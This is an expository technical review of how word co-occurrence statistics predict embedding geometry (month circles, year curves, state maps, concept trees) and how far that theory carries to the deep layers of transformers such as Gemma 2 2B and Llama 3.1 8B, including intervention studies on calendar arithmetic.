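# Do statistical theories of word-embedding geometry extend to the deep layers of language models?

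## Word-embedding geometry from co-occurrence, and what changes with context

A word embedding is a vector, typically a few hundred numbers long, that represents a word. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, learns these vectors only from which words appear near each other in a large body of text, called the corpus. The vectors form surprisingly regular patterns. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", and the vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. These embeddings are static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence.

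Transformers, the networks behind current large language models, also begin with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Each layer then revises this vector using the preceding text, producing a contextual representation. The months of the year form a circle in these representations, as they do in static embeddings. A theory from 2025 and 2026 derives the circle in static embeddings from word counts. It is far less clear how much of that theory carries over to the deep layers of a transformer, and the answer depends partly on what counts as carrying over.

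### From counts to vectors

Slide a window along the corpus and count every pair of words that falls inside it. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of pairs that consist of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the overall share of word $i$. If words fell at random, $P_{ij}$ would equal $P_iP_j$. The co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$, which Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, put at the centre of their theory, records the relative departure from that baseline:

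$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

An entry of $M^\star$ is zero when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, and it always stays between −2 and 2. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), an older measure of the same thing, is the logarithm of $P_{ij}/(P_iP_j)$. For a pair that co-occurs twice as often as chance predicts, $M^\star$ is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. At ten times chance, the values are 1.64 and 2.30. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that PMI equals $M^\star + (M^\star)^3/12$ plus higher-order terms. The two measures diverge for words that almost never co-occur, where PMI goes to minus infinity and $M^\star$ approaches −2.

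Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's training loss is lowest when the inner products of the word vectors equal PMI. But the vectors can only achieve this if they have as many dimensions as the PMI matrix has independent directions, and in practice they have a few hundred dimensions for tens of thousands of words. Word2vec must therefore learn a compressed version, and the 2025 paper shows which one for a close relative of word2vec. It replaces the loss with a fourth-order approximation around zero and chooses the training weights so that every word pair counts equally. The loss then becomes, up to constants, the squared difference between $WW^\top$ and $M^\star$, where row $i$ of $W$ is the vector for word $i$.

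The best solution follows from a standard theorem about eigenvectors. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a pattern of numbers over the vocabulary that comes back unchanged, apart from an overall factor, when one multiplies it by the matrix; the factor is its eigenvalue. With $d$ dimensions available, the optimal embedding takes the $d$ leading eigenvectors $\phi_\mu$ and scales each by the square root of its eigenvalue's magnitude:

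$$W_{i\mu} = \phi_\mu(i)\,\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

The magnitude sign accounts for the negative eigenvalues of $M^\star$, which on Wikipedia are about as common as positive ones. If each word has a single vector, $WW^\top$ cannot have negative eigenvalues, so the model learns only the positive ones. Standard word2vec gives each word two vectors, one as the centre of a window and one as a neighbour, and from a suitable starting point it also learns the negative eigenvalues, but with their sign removed. The Gram matrix of the embeddings (the table of their inner products, which fixes their shape up to rotation) is then the absolute value of $M^\star$ in the matrix sense. Karkada and colleagues give this as the reason the predictions usually miss the overall size of the shape, though they get its wavelengths and relative proportions right.

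The best reason to accept these approximations, drastic as they look, is a comparison on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 200 dimensions for 10,000 words. Word2vec solved 68.0 percent of a standard set of analogies, and direct factorisation of $M^\star$ solved 66.3 percent. Factorising PMI in the same way solved 8.4 percent, because the huge negative entries for word pairs that rarely co-occur dominate the least-squares fit.

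### Why the months form a circle

The eigenvectors of $M^\star$ generally have to be computed numerically, but for the months a symmetry lets us write them down. Suppose the months lie on a scale that runs from −1 to 1 and then wraps around, with neighbours 1/6 apart. Translation symmetry means that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the distance between them, so January and March have the same co-occurrence as June and August. Under this symmetry, $M^\star_{ij} = C(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j))$ for some function $C$, called the kernel. The twelve-by-twelve matrix for the months is then circulant, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

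Now take a wave that fits a whole number of times into the year, $e^{ikx}$, which is shorthand for a cosine and a sine of the same wavelength. Multiplying the matrix by this wave means summing, for the month at $x$, the wave's values at every distance $a$, with $C(a)$ as the weight:

$$\sum_a C(a)\,e^{ik(x+a)} = e^{ikx}\sum_a C(a)\,e^{ika}$$

The sum on the right does not contain $x$. The wave has come back multiplied by a single number, so it is an eigenvector, and the number is the Fourier transform of the kernel at that wavelength. Since $C$ is the same forwards and backwards, the cosine and the sine share an eigenvalue, and these Fourier modes come in pairs. In the pair with $n$ waves to the year, month $m$ gets the coordinates

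$$\sqrt{\lambda_n}\,\big(\cos(2\pi nm/12),\ \sin(2\pi nm/12)\big)$$

up to a common factor. For $n=1$ this puts twelve points 30 degrees apart on a circle. For $n=2$ the points go round twice as fast, and one coordinate of that pair, added as a third dimension, bends the circle into the saddle that the literature calls a Pringle. Higher modes add finer ripples. There is also a constant mode, which disappears when one subtracts the average vector.

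Which mode dominates depends on the kernel. A simple choice is exponential decay, summed over laps of the year because "January" near "April" may mean last January or next:

$$C(\Delta x) = \sum_{r} e^{-|\Delta x + 2r|/\sigma}$$

Here $r$ runs over all whole numbers and $\sigma$ sets how fast the association fades. With an illustrative value of $\sigma = 0.5$, and ignoring wrap-around, the association drops by about 28 percent with each month of separation. For many evenly spaced points, the squared amplitude of mode $n$ is $2\sigma/(1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2)$. The same paper gives an exact formula for a finite number of points.

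| Mode $n$ | What it draws | Squared amplitude, many points | Squared amplitude, twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the circle | 0.288 | 0.298 |
| 2 | first ripple | 0.092 | 0.102 |
| 3 | second ripple | 0.043 | 0.054 |

So the circle carries about three times the variance of the first ripple. For the twelve months, the circle accounts for 56 percent of the total variance and the first ripple for 19 percent. This is why a plot of the top two principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) shows a clean circle. The ratio rises towards four if the kernel fades more slowly, and falls towards one, where the circle no longer stands out, if the kernel fades very abruptly.

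Real counts follow the pattern fairly well. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) rederived the circle on text8, a 17-million-token extract of Wikipedia, after separating the month "May" from the verb. A kernel that depends only on the distance between two months reproduces the individual entries of the table with an $R^2$ of 0.87. The median step between neighbouring months is 31 degrees in the plane of the circle and 66 degrees in the plane of the first ripple, compared with ideal values of 30 and 60. On a much larger Wikipedia corpus, Karkada and colleagues found that the exponential kernel fits closely except on the diagonal, where a month is paired with itself. They point out that adding a constant to the diagonal raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves the waves and their order unchanged. However, it does change the ratios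 between the amplitudes.

The method also covers other shapes. Years lie on a scale with two ends, so their matrix is not circulant. The modes are still sines and cosines, but because of the ends, their wavelengths do not fit into the scale a whole number of times, so the years form an open, bent curve. In Wikipedia embeddings, that curve has kinks at the two world wars, where heavy coverage breaks the symmetry. Storan and colleagues extend the argument from shifts to any group of symmetries, with Fourier modes as the cyclic case. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, assume that co-occurrence counts fall as concepts get farther apart on a family tree, and derive vectors that separate plants from animals first and birds from fish later.

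The wave argument applies to any table in which the similarity between two months depends only on the distance between them, whether or not the entries are word counts. All such tables have the same eigenvectors, so a circle alone, in a transformer or elsewhere, is weak evidence about what produced it.

The circle also does not depend on how often the months co-occur with each other. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of $M^\star$ to zero, the value for words that co-occur only by chance, and computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season, such as "ski", which often appears near "December", and "beach", which often appears near "August". If each of $N$ seasonal words is most frequent at its own time of year, the PMI of any two depends only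 on the gap between those times, and the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, so zeroing 144 entries barely changes them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words "one" to "seventeen" did not restore it.

### What a transformer adds

Much of the vocabulary for describing a transformer's insides comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model looks up a static vector for each input token. The residual stream at that token's position is a running vector that starts as this static vector, and every later block adds its output to it. The blocks alternate between attention and MLP layers.

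An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For the token at position $j$, a head computes weights $p_1, \dots, p_j$ over that position and all earlier ones. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The head then adds

$$z_j = \sum_{i \le j} p_i\, v(x_i)$$

to the residual stream, where $x_i$ is the current vector at position $i$ and $v$ is a linear map fixed after training. The weights come from comparing $x_j$ with each $x_i$, so they change with the text. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network with a nonlinear step that works on each position separately. Layer norm rescales a vector to a standard size before a block uses it.

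A transformer with no blocks has only two tables: the embedding, which turns a token into a vector, and the unembedding, which turns a vector into scores for the next token. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best approximate the log-probabilities of adjacent word pairs. This is close to word2vec's task, so the static theory applies almost unchanged. In a transformer with blocks, the vector for "October" after ten layers is the static vector plus the outputs of ten attention layers and ten MLPs, and most of those outputs depend on the preceding words. Nava and Wyart found their hierarchical pattern in the unembedding of Google's Gemma 2B, which has one fixed vector per token, so their test on a large language model does not cover vectors that change with context.

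Comparing deep layers with static embeddings requires one vector per word. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) get this vector by averaging. They call a vocabulary entry a token type, and define its type centroid at a given layer as the mean of its contextual representations over every occurrence in a corpus. The average discards whatever a particular context contributed, which can be the interesting part. For example, a static vector for "May" has to serve both the month and the verb, so it sits off the circle. In Gemma 2 2B, the distortion fades once the prompt makes clear that a month is coming. Karkada and colleagues say their theory does not explain this.

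### Three senses in which the theory could extend

The most modest claim is that the same shape appears in deep layers. This is easy to test by extracting the vectors for the months at some layer, finding their principal components and comparing these with the predicted waves. Karkada and colleagues report a good match in Gemma 2 2B. By the wave argument, though, a match shows only that shifting every month by the same amount leaves the similarities between their vectors at that layer unchanged.

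A stronger claim is that the same statistics cause the shape in deep layers. A deep circle might be the input embedding's circle, carried along in the residual stream, or the network might build it afresh because a circle helps with sums such as "five months after November". Telling these apart requires intervening on the training text or the network. Deleting every sentence that contains two months would not work, because the months' co-occurrence with seasonal words would preserve the circle even in word2vec. Karkada and colleagues rely on earlier findings that language models learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones. These findings make it plausible that pairwise symmetry keeps shaping what the models learn later, but the evidence is circumstantial.

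The most demanding claim is that one can derive the layer computation itself from data. For static embeddings, such a derivation exists, and it gets the vectors from co-occurrence counts without examining a trained model. A counterpart for a transformer would have to predict from the corpus where each head attends and what each MLP does. A less demanding approach is to measure attention in a trained model and predict the rest. Such predictions can be accurate and useful, but they leave unexplained the attention they take as input.

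A model could satisfy any of these claims without satisfying the next. Adler and colleagues object to accounts based only on co-occurrence for roughly this reason. They argue that such accounts give a static geometry, whereas each layer of a running model changes the geometry through attention to the surrounding text.

### Why a context has no row of counts

A full derivation is also difficult because whole texts rarely repeat in the data. The matrix $M^\star$ works because individual words recur. "October" appears in many sentences, so its row of counts is a stable average over them. A vector in a deep layer depends on the whole preceding text, and with a vocabulary of 25,000 words there are about $10^{44}$ possible sequences of just ten words.

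Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured how often token sequences in new text also occur in the Pile, a training corpus of 334 billion tokens. In Reddit posts and scientific writing from after the Pile was collected, only 5 percent of two-token sequences were new, compared with 98 percent of ten-token sequences. The longest sequence ending at a given point in these documents that also occurred in the Pile averaged 4.74 tokens. Shortening contexts to a length that does repeat leaves out most of the text available to a transformer, and the tables needed to store them still grow large quickly. *Infini-gram* (2024) estimates that a table of five-token sequences for a 1.4-trillion-token corpus would fill 28 terabytes.

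One line of work, which includes *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025), still factorises a co-occurrence matrix, but the rows are contexts and the columns are next words, whereas both were words before. A context that occurs only once has a row with a single entry, for the word that followed it. Two such contexts that are near-paraphrases but have different next words then have no entries in common, and the eigenvectors of the matrix would reflect accidents of the sample. Word2vec avoids this problem by pooling every context of a word into one row. A theory of deep layers needs a finer rule for which contexts to treat as alike, and the rule a trained transformer uses is a large part of what the theory has to explain.

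## Months, years and US states inside Gemma 2 2B

A context has no row of counts, but an experimenter can hold the context fixed and vary only the last word. Karkada and colleagues did this in *Symmetries in language statistics shape the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026), the most direct test so far of the static theory on a deep model. They used Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, 26 blocks and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token.

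### Three prompts and 26 layers

The experiment used three templates: "The month of the year is x", "In the year x" and "The location of the US state x". Karkada and colleagues filled in each month, year or state and recorded the residual stream at the last token after every block. They computed the principal components and the Gram matrix of each group of words and compared them with the predictions.

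For months and years, the predictions come from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and use no measurements of Gemma. Two words count as co-occurring if they fall within 16 positions of each other, with more weight for closer pairs. An exponential kernel fitted to the resulting $M^\star$ gives the expected waves.

All twelve months use the same template, so each month has exactly one vector per layer, as in a static embedding. If the words before the month contribute the same vector to all twelve prompts, subtracting the average removes it. The test therefore shows what 26 blocks do to a word's vector in one chosen sentence, but not how that vector varies between sentences, which is the main feature that distinguishes a contextual representation.

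Karkada and colleagues extracted representations from every layer, but they do not say which layer the main plots show. The choice could matter, because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports a calendar circle on many but not all layers of two other models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. A plot from a single layer shows that the shape occurs somewhere in the network, but not how many layers it persists through. Only the plots about "May", described below, follow the months from layer to layer.

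### The month circle and the sizes of its waves

In Gemma, the months form the predicted circle in calendar order, and their Gram matrix has the predicted banded pattern, with similarity depending on the gap between two months. The comparison is largely visual and covers the shapes and order of the waves, but not their absolute size, which the theory already gets wrong for word embeddings because $M^\star$ has negative eigenvalues.

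A transformer adds another reason why the sizes are hard to predict. Take a simplified MLP neuron that outputs its input when the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and suppose its input follows the annual wave $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the month's angle on the circle. Its output is

$$\max(0,\cos\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi} + \frac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \dots$$

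The neuron halves the annual wave and creates a twice-yearly wave of amplitude 0.21. An MLP that treats all twelve months alike can therefore preserve the Fourier modes while changing their relative sizes by amounts that depend on the trained weights. This fits the visual result that the kind of shape is predictable from symmetry, but its proportions at a given layer need not match those in the word counts.

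### Years without a token of their own

Gemma's vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 lie along an open curve like the one the theory predicts. This is in one respect more surprising than the month circle, because the curve cannot come from Gemma's input embedding. In the Wikipedia model, "1735" is a word with its own row of counts, but Gemma splits numbers into single digits. The last token of "1735" is "5", so the residual stream at that position starts with the same static vector as for "1835" or "1905". Attention must have brought in the earlier digits, and later computation must have arranged the results roughly by date.

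The static theory does not explain that construction. The curve is also weaker evidence than it may seem that co-occurrence counts play a role, because a network that merely represented the size of a number smoothly would also produce an open curve.

Splitting numbers into digits also affects how Gemma represents years. Karkada and colleagues found bright stripes in Gemma's Gram matrix for years that share their last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935. Whether two years share a last digit depends only on the gap between them, so the stripes are compatible with translation symmetry, but they conflict with the assumption that similarity fades steadily with distance. A kernel with a bump every ten years gives extra weight to waves with a ten-year period, whereas a smoothly fading kernel would rank those waves far below the slow ones. The argument from symmetry to waves therefore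 still works, but Gemma's kernel is partly shaped by the tokeniser, an effect that is absent from Wikipedia counts.

The wave picture also explains an earlier finding about large language models. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark showed in 2023 that a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, can recover dates and locations from a model's internal representations, even from a small number of principal components. A position on a line can be written as a sum of sine waves, with the amplitude of the $n$th wave proportional to $1/n$. If the probe uses the first $R$ waves, the remaining squared error is about $6/(\pi^2R)$ of the total variance, or 5 percent for $R = 12$. Each wave takes two principal components, so 24 components are enough to reach that error. Karkada and colleagues proved a bound of this form for evenly spaced words and checked the decoding on Wikipedia embeddings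 for the years 1900 to 2020.

### A map of 48 states

For the states, the prediction does not come from word counts at all. Karkada and colleagues assumed that the co-occurrence of two states falls with the distance $d$ between their centres, measured roughly in degrees:

$$M^\star_{ij} = 10\,e^{-d_{ij}/20}$$

The team chose the values 10 and 20 by visual inspection and reports that the predicted patterns are not sensitive to the choice. The value 10 is far outside the range of −2 to 2 that $M^\star$ can take, but a constant factor only rescales the eigenvectors' contributions without changing the eigenvectors. Because the states do not lie on a regular grid, the eigenvectors are not exact waves, and the team computed them numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so neighbouring states have similar values.

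Similar slow patterns appear in Wikipedia embeddings, in EmbeddingGemma (a 308-million-parameter text embedding model), and in Gemma 2 2B. The plots for Gemma 2 2B leave out the first principal component, which is strongly active for states whose names take two tokens, such as "West Virginia" and "New York". Ten of the 48 states have two-word names. Gemma's state vectors therefore differ most by how the name is written, and geography comes second. Leaving out this component is reasonable when testing whether a map is present, but the static theory would not have predicted this order.

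### "May" with and without a sentence

"May" is the one case in which the experiment changes the context. Its distortion in static embeddings follows from how the counts combine. If a share $p$ of its occurrences refer to the month, then the ratio of its co-occurrence with another word $j$ to the chance level is a weighted average over its uses:

$$\frac{P_{\text{may},j}}{P_{\text{may}}P_j} = p\,r^{\text{month}}_j + (1-p)\,r^{\text{other}}_j$$

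Suppose a quarter of the occurrences of "may" refer to the month, that the month co-occurs with "December" at ten times the chance level, and that the other uses co-occur with it at the chance level. The combined ratio is then 3.25, and the entry of $M^\star$ falls from 1.64 to 1.06. The same dilution weakens the link between "may" and every other month, which pulls the vector for "may" off the circle. Lower-casing the Wikipedia corpus merged the month with the verb completely. Gemma has a separate token for the capitalised "May", which is less ambiguous but still covers surnames and the verb at the start of a sentence.

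When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma each month name alone as the prompt, "May" stayed off the circle through all the layers. When they used the template "The month of the year is x", the distortion faded as the vectors passed through the network. Both runs used the same weights and number of blocks, so depth does not correct "May" without the preceding words.

The preceding words also cannot correct the position of "May" just by adding a "this is a month" vector to the last word, because that would shift all twelve months equally and leave the shape of the circle unchanged. For "May" to move relative to the other months, the update has to depend on both the context and the word. This could happen if the attention weights at "May" differ from those at "June", or if an MLP responds differently to "May" in a calendar context. Both are nonlinear steps that the static theory leaves out.

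Giving each sense of a word its own row of counts might repair the static account. Storan and colleagues did something similar when they separated the month from the verb in text8, but they had to decide which occurrences belonged together before counting. Gemma separates the senses using the prompt, and an explanation of its deep layers would have to derive that step from the training text. The result also shows only a single word and doesn't identify which heads or MLPs separate the senses.

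### Why the circle survives without month–month counts

In word embeddings, the months still form a circle even when every month–month entry of $M^\star$ is set to zero. The ICML abstract describes this test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together, but the plotted experiment edits only the table of counts. Deleting the sentences would instead have pushed the month–month entries towards −2 and removed many counts that link months to other words.

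The result depends on compression. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of the edited table would reproduce the zeros too. With far fewer dimensions than words, it can keep only patterns that many words share, such as the season. The resulting inner products between months closely match the original month–month entries, even though the edited table did not contain them.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden variable, the time of year $t$. Each seasonal word $i$ has a preferred date $t_i$, and its probability rises and falls around that date:

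$$P(i \mid t) = P_i\,[1 + g(t - t_i)]$$

The function $g$ is symmetric, peaks at zero and averages to zero over the year. Assume that, once the date is given, words occur independently of each other. Averaging over a year of length $T$ then gives

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,[1 + K(t_i - t_j)], \qquad K(\Delta) = \frac{1}{T}\int g(u)\,g(u+\Delta)\,du$$

Translation symmetry, which the basic theory assumes for the months, follows here from a simpler assumption about all seasonal words.

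An example shows why the edited entries matter so little. Suppose $g$ is a cosine with height 0.5. Then $K$ is a cosine with height 0.125, so two words with the same preferred date co-occur 12.5 percent more often than chance, and two words half a year apart co-occur 12.5 percent less often. If 1,000 such words, including the twelve months, are spread evenly over the year, the table has two eigenvalues of about 62.5, one for the cosine and one for the sine, and the rest are close to zero. The largest eigenvalues of the month–month block on its own are only 0.75.

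Each month's coordinate in one of the large eigenvectors is a weighted sum over all 1,000 words. Zeroing the month–month block removes twelve of those terms, which shrinks the months' circle by about 1.2 percent and leaves its shape intact. With more seasonal words, the gap between the large eigenvalues and the rest widens while the edited block stays the same size, so the leading eigenvectors barely move, by standard theorems on perturbed matrices. In the real data, the error in the reconstructed month positions fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{H}$, where $H$ is the number of strongly seasonal helper words added, and more slowly with random words.

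Words differ in more than season, so an extended version of the model also gives each word yes-or-no attributes, such as singular or plural, which affect co-occurrence independently of the season. Because the probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, and PMI is the sum of a seasonal part and a part for each attribute. These parts have separate eigenvectors, so the circle remains alongside the directions for the attributes.

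Gemma's circle may have the same origin, but Karkada and colleagues did not test this. They edited a table and factorised it again, but did not retrain a transformer on altered text or intervene on the circle inside Gemma. The seasonal signal is spread over so much of the vocabulary that almost any model trained on ordinary text would encounter it, and the circle probably does not depend on the sentences that mention several months. However, a transformer also learns from word order, and it could pick up the sequence of months from lists and dates even if it ignored seasonal words.

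*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) narrows this gap a little. It describes a small transformer trained on Wikipedia text to predict, at each position, which of 16,000 vocabulary items had already appeared in a passage of up to 512 tokens. The months still formed an ordered circle, so a network with attention and an MLP can learn the circle from a target that records which words appear together but not their order. However, the circle was in the unembedding weights, where each word again has one fixed vector.

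### Trees of concepts

Calendar months are a convenient test because their symmetry is simple. Nava and Wyart applied the same approach to the "is-a" relations in WordNet, a dictionary database in which a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. They assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the number of steps between two words in this tree. On Wikipedia, the average entry of $M^\star$ for words $d$ steps apart falls roughly as $1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$, or about 71 percent per step.

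Swapping the two branches below any word leaves all the distances unchanged, and this symmetry plays the role that shifting along the calendar plays for months. Suppose a pattern is positive on the animals and negative on the plants, with equal strength for all words at the same level. When the matrix is applied to this pattern, the contributions of the two branches cancel at the root, and the result is again positive on one branch and negative on the other. Some of these patterns are therefore eigenvectors, as the waves are for months.

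For a tree of seven words, with "organism" above "plant" and "animal", and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" below those, the fitted kernel gives these leading eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing; all seven words have the same sign |
| 2.71 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 (twice) | flower from tree, and bird from fish |
| 1.73 | general words from specific ones |

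Nava and Wyart prove that if the tree is regular and co-occurrence falls with distance, the eigenvalue of the main contrast at a higher branching point is at least as large as that of the main contrast lower down. The matrix for a taller branch contains the matrix for a shorter one as its upper-left corner, and extending a symmetric matrix in this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue. But some gaps between eigenvalues are small, such as the one between 1.80 and 1.73, so modest noise can mix neighbouring eigenvectors.

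For this reason, their test compares whole sets of eigenvectors. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words, and measured how much the space spanned by the top $k$ eigenvectors of the model's Gram matrix overlaps with the space spanned by the predicted top $k$. The score is 1 for perfect overlap and averages $k/15$ for a random choice. The excess over $k/15$, summed over all values of $k$, averages 0 for a random choice and is 7 at best. They plot the scores as curves, which lie well above those for shuffled words both in word embeddings and in the unembedding of Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. With 7-word trees, 144 root words qualified, and most still scored higher than a control that shuffled the words within each tree.

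Kiho Park and colleagues had argued that the step from a parent concept to a child should be at right angles to the parent's vector, so that a model can change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". In the same work, Nava and Wyart found approximately right angles in vectors built only from their fitted kernel, so right angles in Gemma don't prove that it has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Finding them in both places also doesn't show that co-occurrence produced them in Gemma.

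In a supplementary check, Nava and Wyart tested activations from the middle layer of Gemma 2B and of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The agreement was above both shuffled controls but "much weaker" than in the unembeddings. They did not whiten the activations, a step that equalises the variance in all directions, but this does not explain the difference, because unembeddings without whitening also agreed better. The prompts might explain some of it. Each was a single capitalised word or name, such as "Animal", and "May" was also off its circle with this kind of prompt. The WordNet words were not tested in sentences, so it is unclear whether the middle layers represent less of the hierarchy or represent it only when the prompt gives more context.

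## Weekday and month circles in the middle layers, and whether models compute with them

The month circle inside Gemma has the shape that word counts predict, but this does not show that later layers use it. The circle could be a trace of the training text with no effect on the output, or it could be a variable, meaning that later layers use a month's position on the circle to produce the answer. Researchers test this by altering the circle inside a running model and checking whether the answer changes. Weekdays and months suit this test because a question such as "What month is six months after August?" has an obvious solution on a circle, which is to start at August and turn halfway round.

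### Writing another day onto the circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first posted in 2024, reports the early experiments of this kind. The researchers searched for circles with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped similar directions and inspected the groups. They found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B. They inspected about 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700 groups and found no other shape as clear.

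A model can have weekday and month circles and still fail at calendar arithmetic. The team gave each model 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. GPT-2 has both circles, but it got only 8 weekday prompts and 10 month prompts right, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143.

For Mistral and Llama, the team then intervened at the token for the starting day. It took the five leading principal components of that token's vectors at one layer and fitted a linear map from them to an ideal circle with the seven days evenly spaced. It then changed the vector's circle coordinates to those of another day, such as Thursday, and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. The two circle coordinates were then the only information about the starting day at that token.

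In the early layers, this switched the answer almost as effectively as copying in the whole vector from a prompt about Thursday. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score was on average 2.58 above the old one's, which corresponds to odds of about 13 to 1. Writing to the plane the sparse autoencoder found gave a margin of 2.01. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the starting day to the last token.

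So later layers in these two models use the circle at the starting day's token, but the experiment shows only that they read the day from it. A model that looked up the day in a seven-entry table would pass the same test without moving around the circle from Monday to Wednesday. The last token, where the MLPs compute the answer, had no circle in its leading principal components. At layer 25 of Mistral, a circle for the answer appeared only after the team used regression to remove everything the starting day and the number of days explained separately.

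### August as the number eight

Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the same model, appears to use ordinary addition instead of moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced how it answers questions about months, weekdays and hours in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. For "six months after August", attention copies the six to the last token at around layer 15 and copies August there soon after. The MLP in layer 18 then computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February.

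To locate these quantities, the team searched for small subspaces of the residual stream whose contents it could swap between prompts. If a subspace holds the starting month, moving its contents from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked on 93 percent of test pairs for the starting month and 98 percent for the number of months. After that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the answer worked 85 percent of the time.

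The same method works between tasks. Moving the result of "6+8=" into a month question tends to produce "February". Moving the result of "six months after August" into an addition prompt produces 14 or sometimes, for unclear reasons, 114. This revealed the expected sum for more than 60 percent of month questions and never produced a month. The sums 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although both stand for March and would be the same point on a twelve-month circle.

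The model's mistakes also suggest that it adds numbers and then converts the sum to a month, rather than rotating along a circle. Llama answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68 percent when the sum fell in the second year and 31 percent in the third. If the model rotated along a circle, there would be no reason for accuracy to drop after December. For questions that Llama got wrong, moving its internal result into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63 percent of cases, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum back to a month.

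Llama does use circles to add, but their periods suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain addition prompts and found that the model represents a sum $n$ by the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/T),\ \sin(2\pi n/T)\big), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100$$

On the circle of period 10, the sum 14 sits at 144 degrees and the sum 2 at 72 degrees. Large periods give the rough size of a number and small ones sharpen it. An MLP in Llama can add angles because each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums of its input, and adding angles requires products:

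$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

The team identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that MLP, that write to these circles. In the hours task, 17 of them read mainly the starting time through one weighted sum and mainly the number of hours through the other. Accuracy depends heavily on this small group:

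| Task | Unmodified | Only the 28 neurons active in layer 18's MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Addition up to 100 + 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

Accuracy stays well above guessing without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model also contribute. To steer the answer by setting the sum's coordinates directly, the team had to scale them up tenfold, and the method largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Weekdays behave as if Monday were number 5, which the team could not explain. The team studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and did not work out how later layers turn 14 into February.

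### What remains for the month circle

The month circle is present at the month's own token throughout the network, but at the last token Feucht and colleagues could reliably detect it only from layers 22 to 25, well after the addition. Their probe searched only the five leading principal components, and in Mistral larger patterns had obscured the answer circle, so failing to detect the circle at layer 18 is, by itself, weak evidence that it is absent. The swaps between month questions and plain addition are much better evidence that the model represents the sum as an ordinary number at that layer.

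Before the addition, then, the circle can pass the question's starting month to later layers, and the 2024 interventions tested this role. After the addition, the circle arranges the possible answers near the output.

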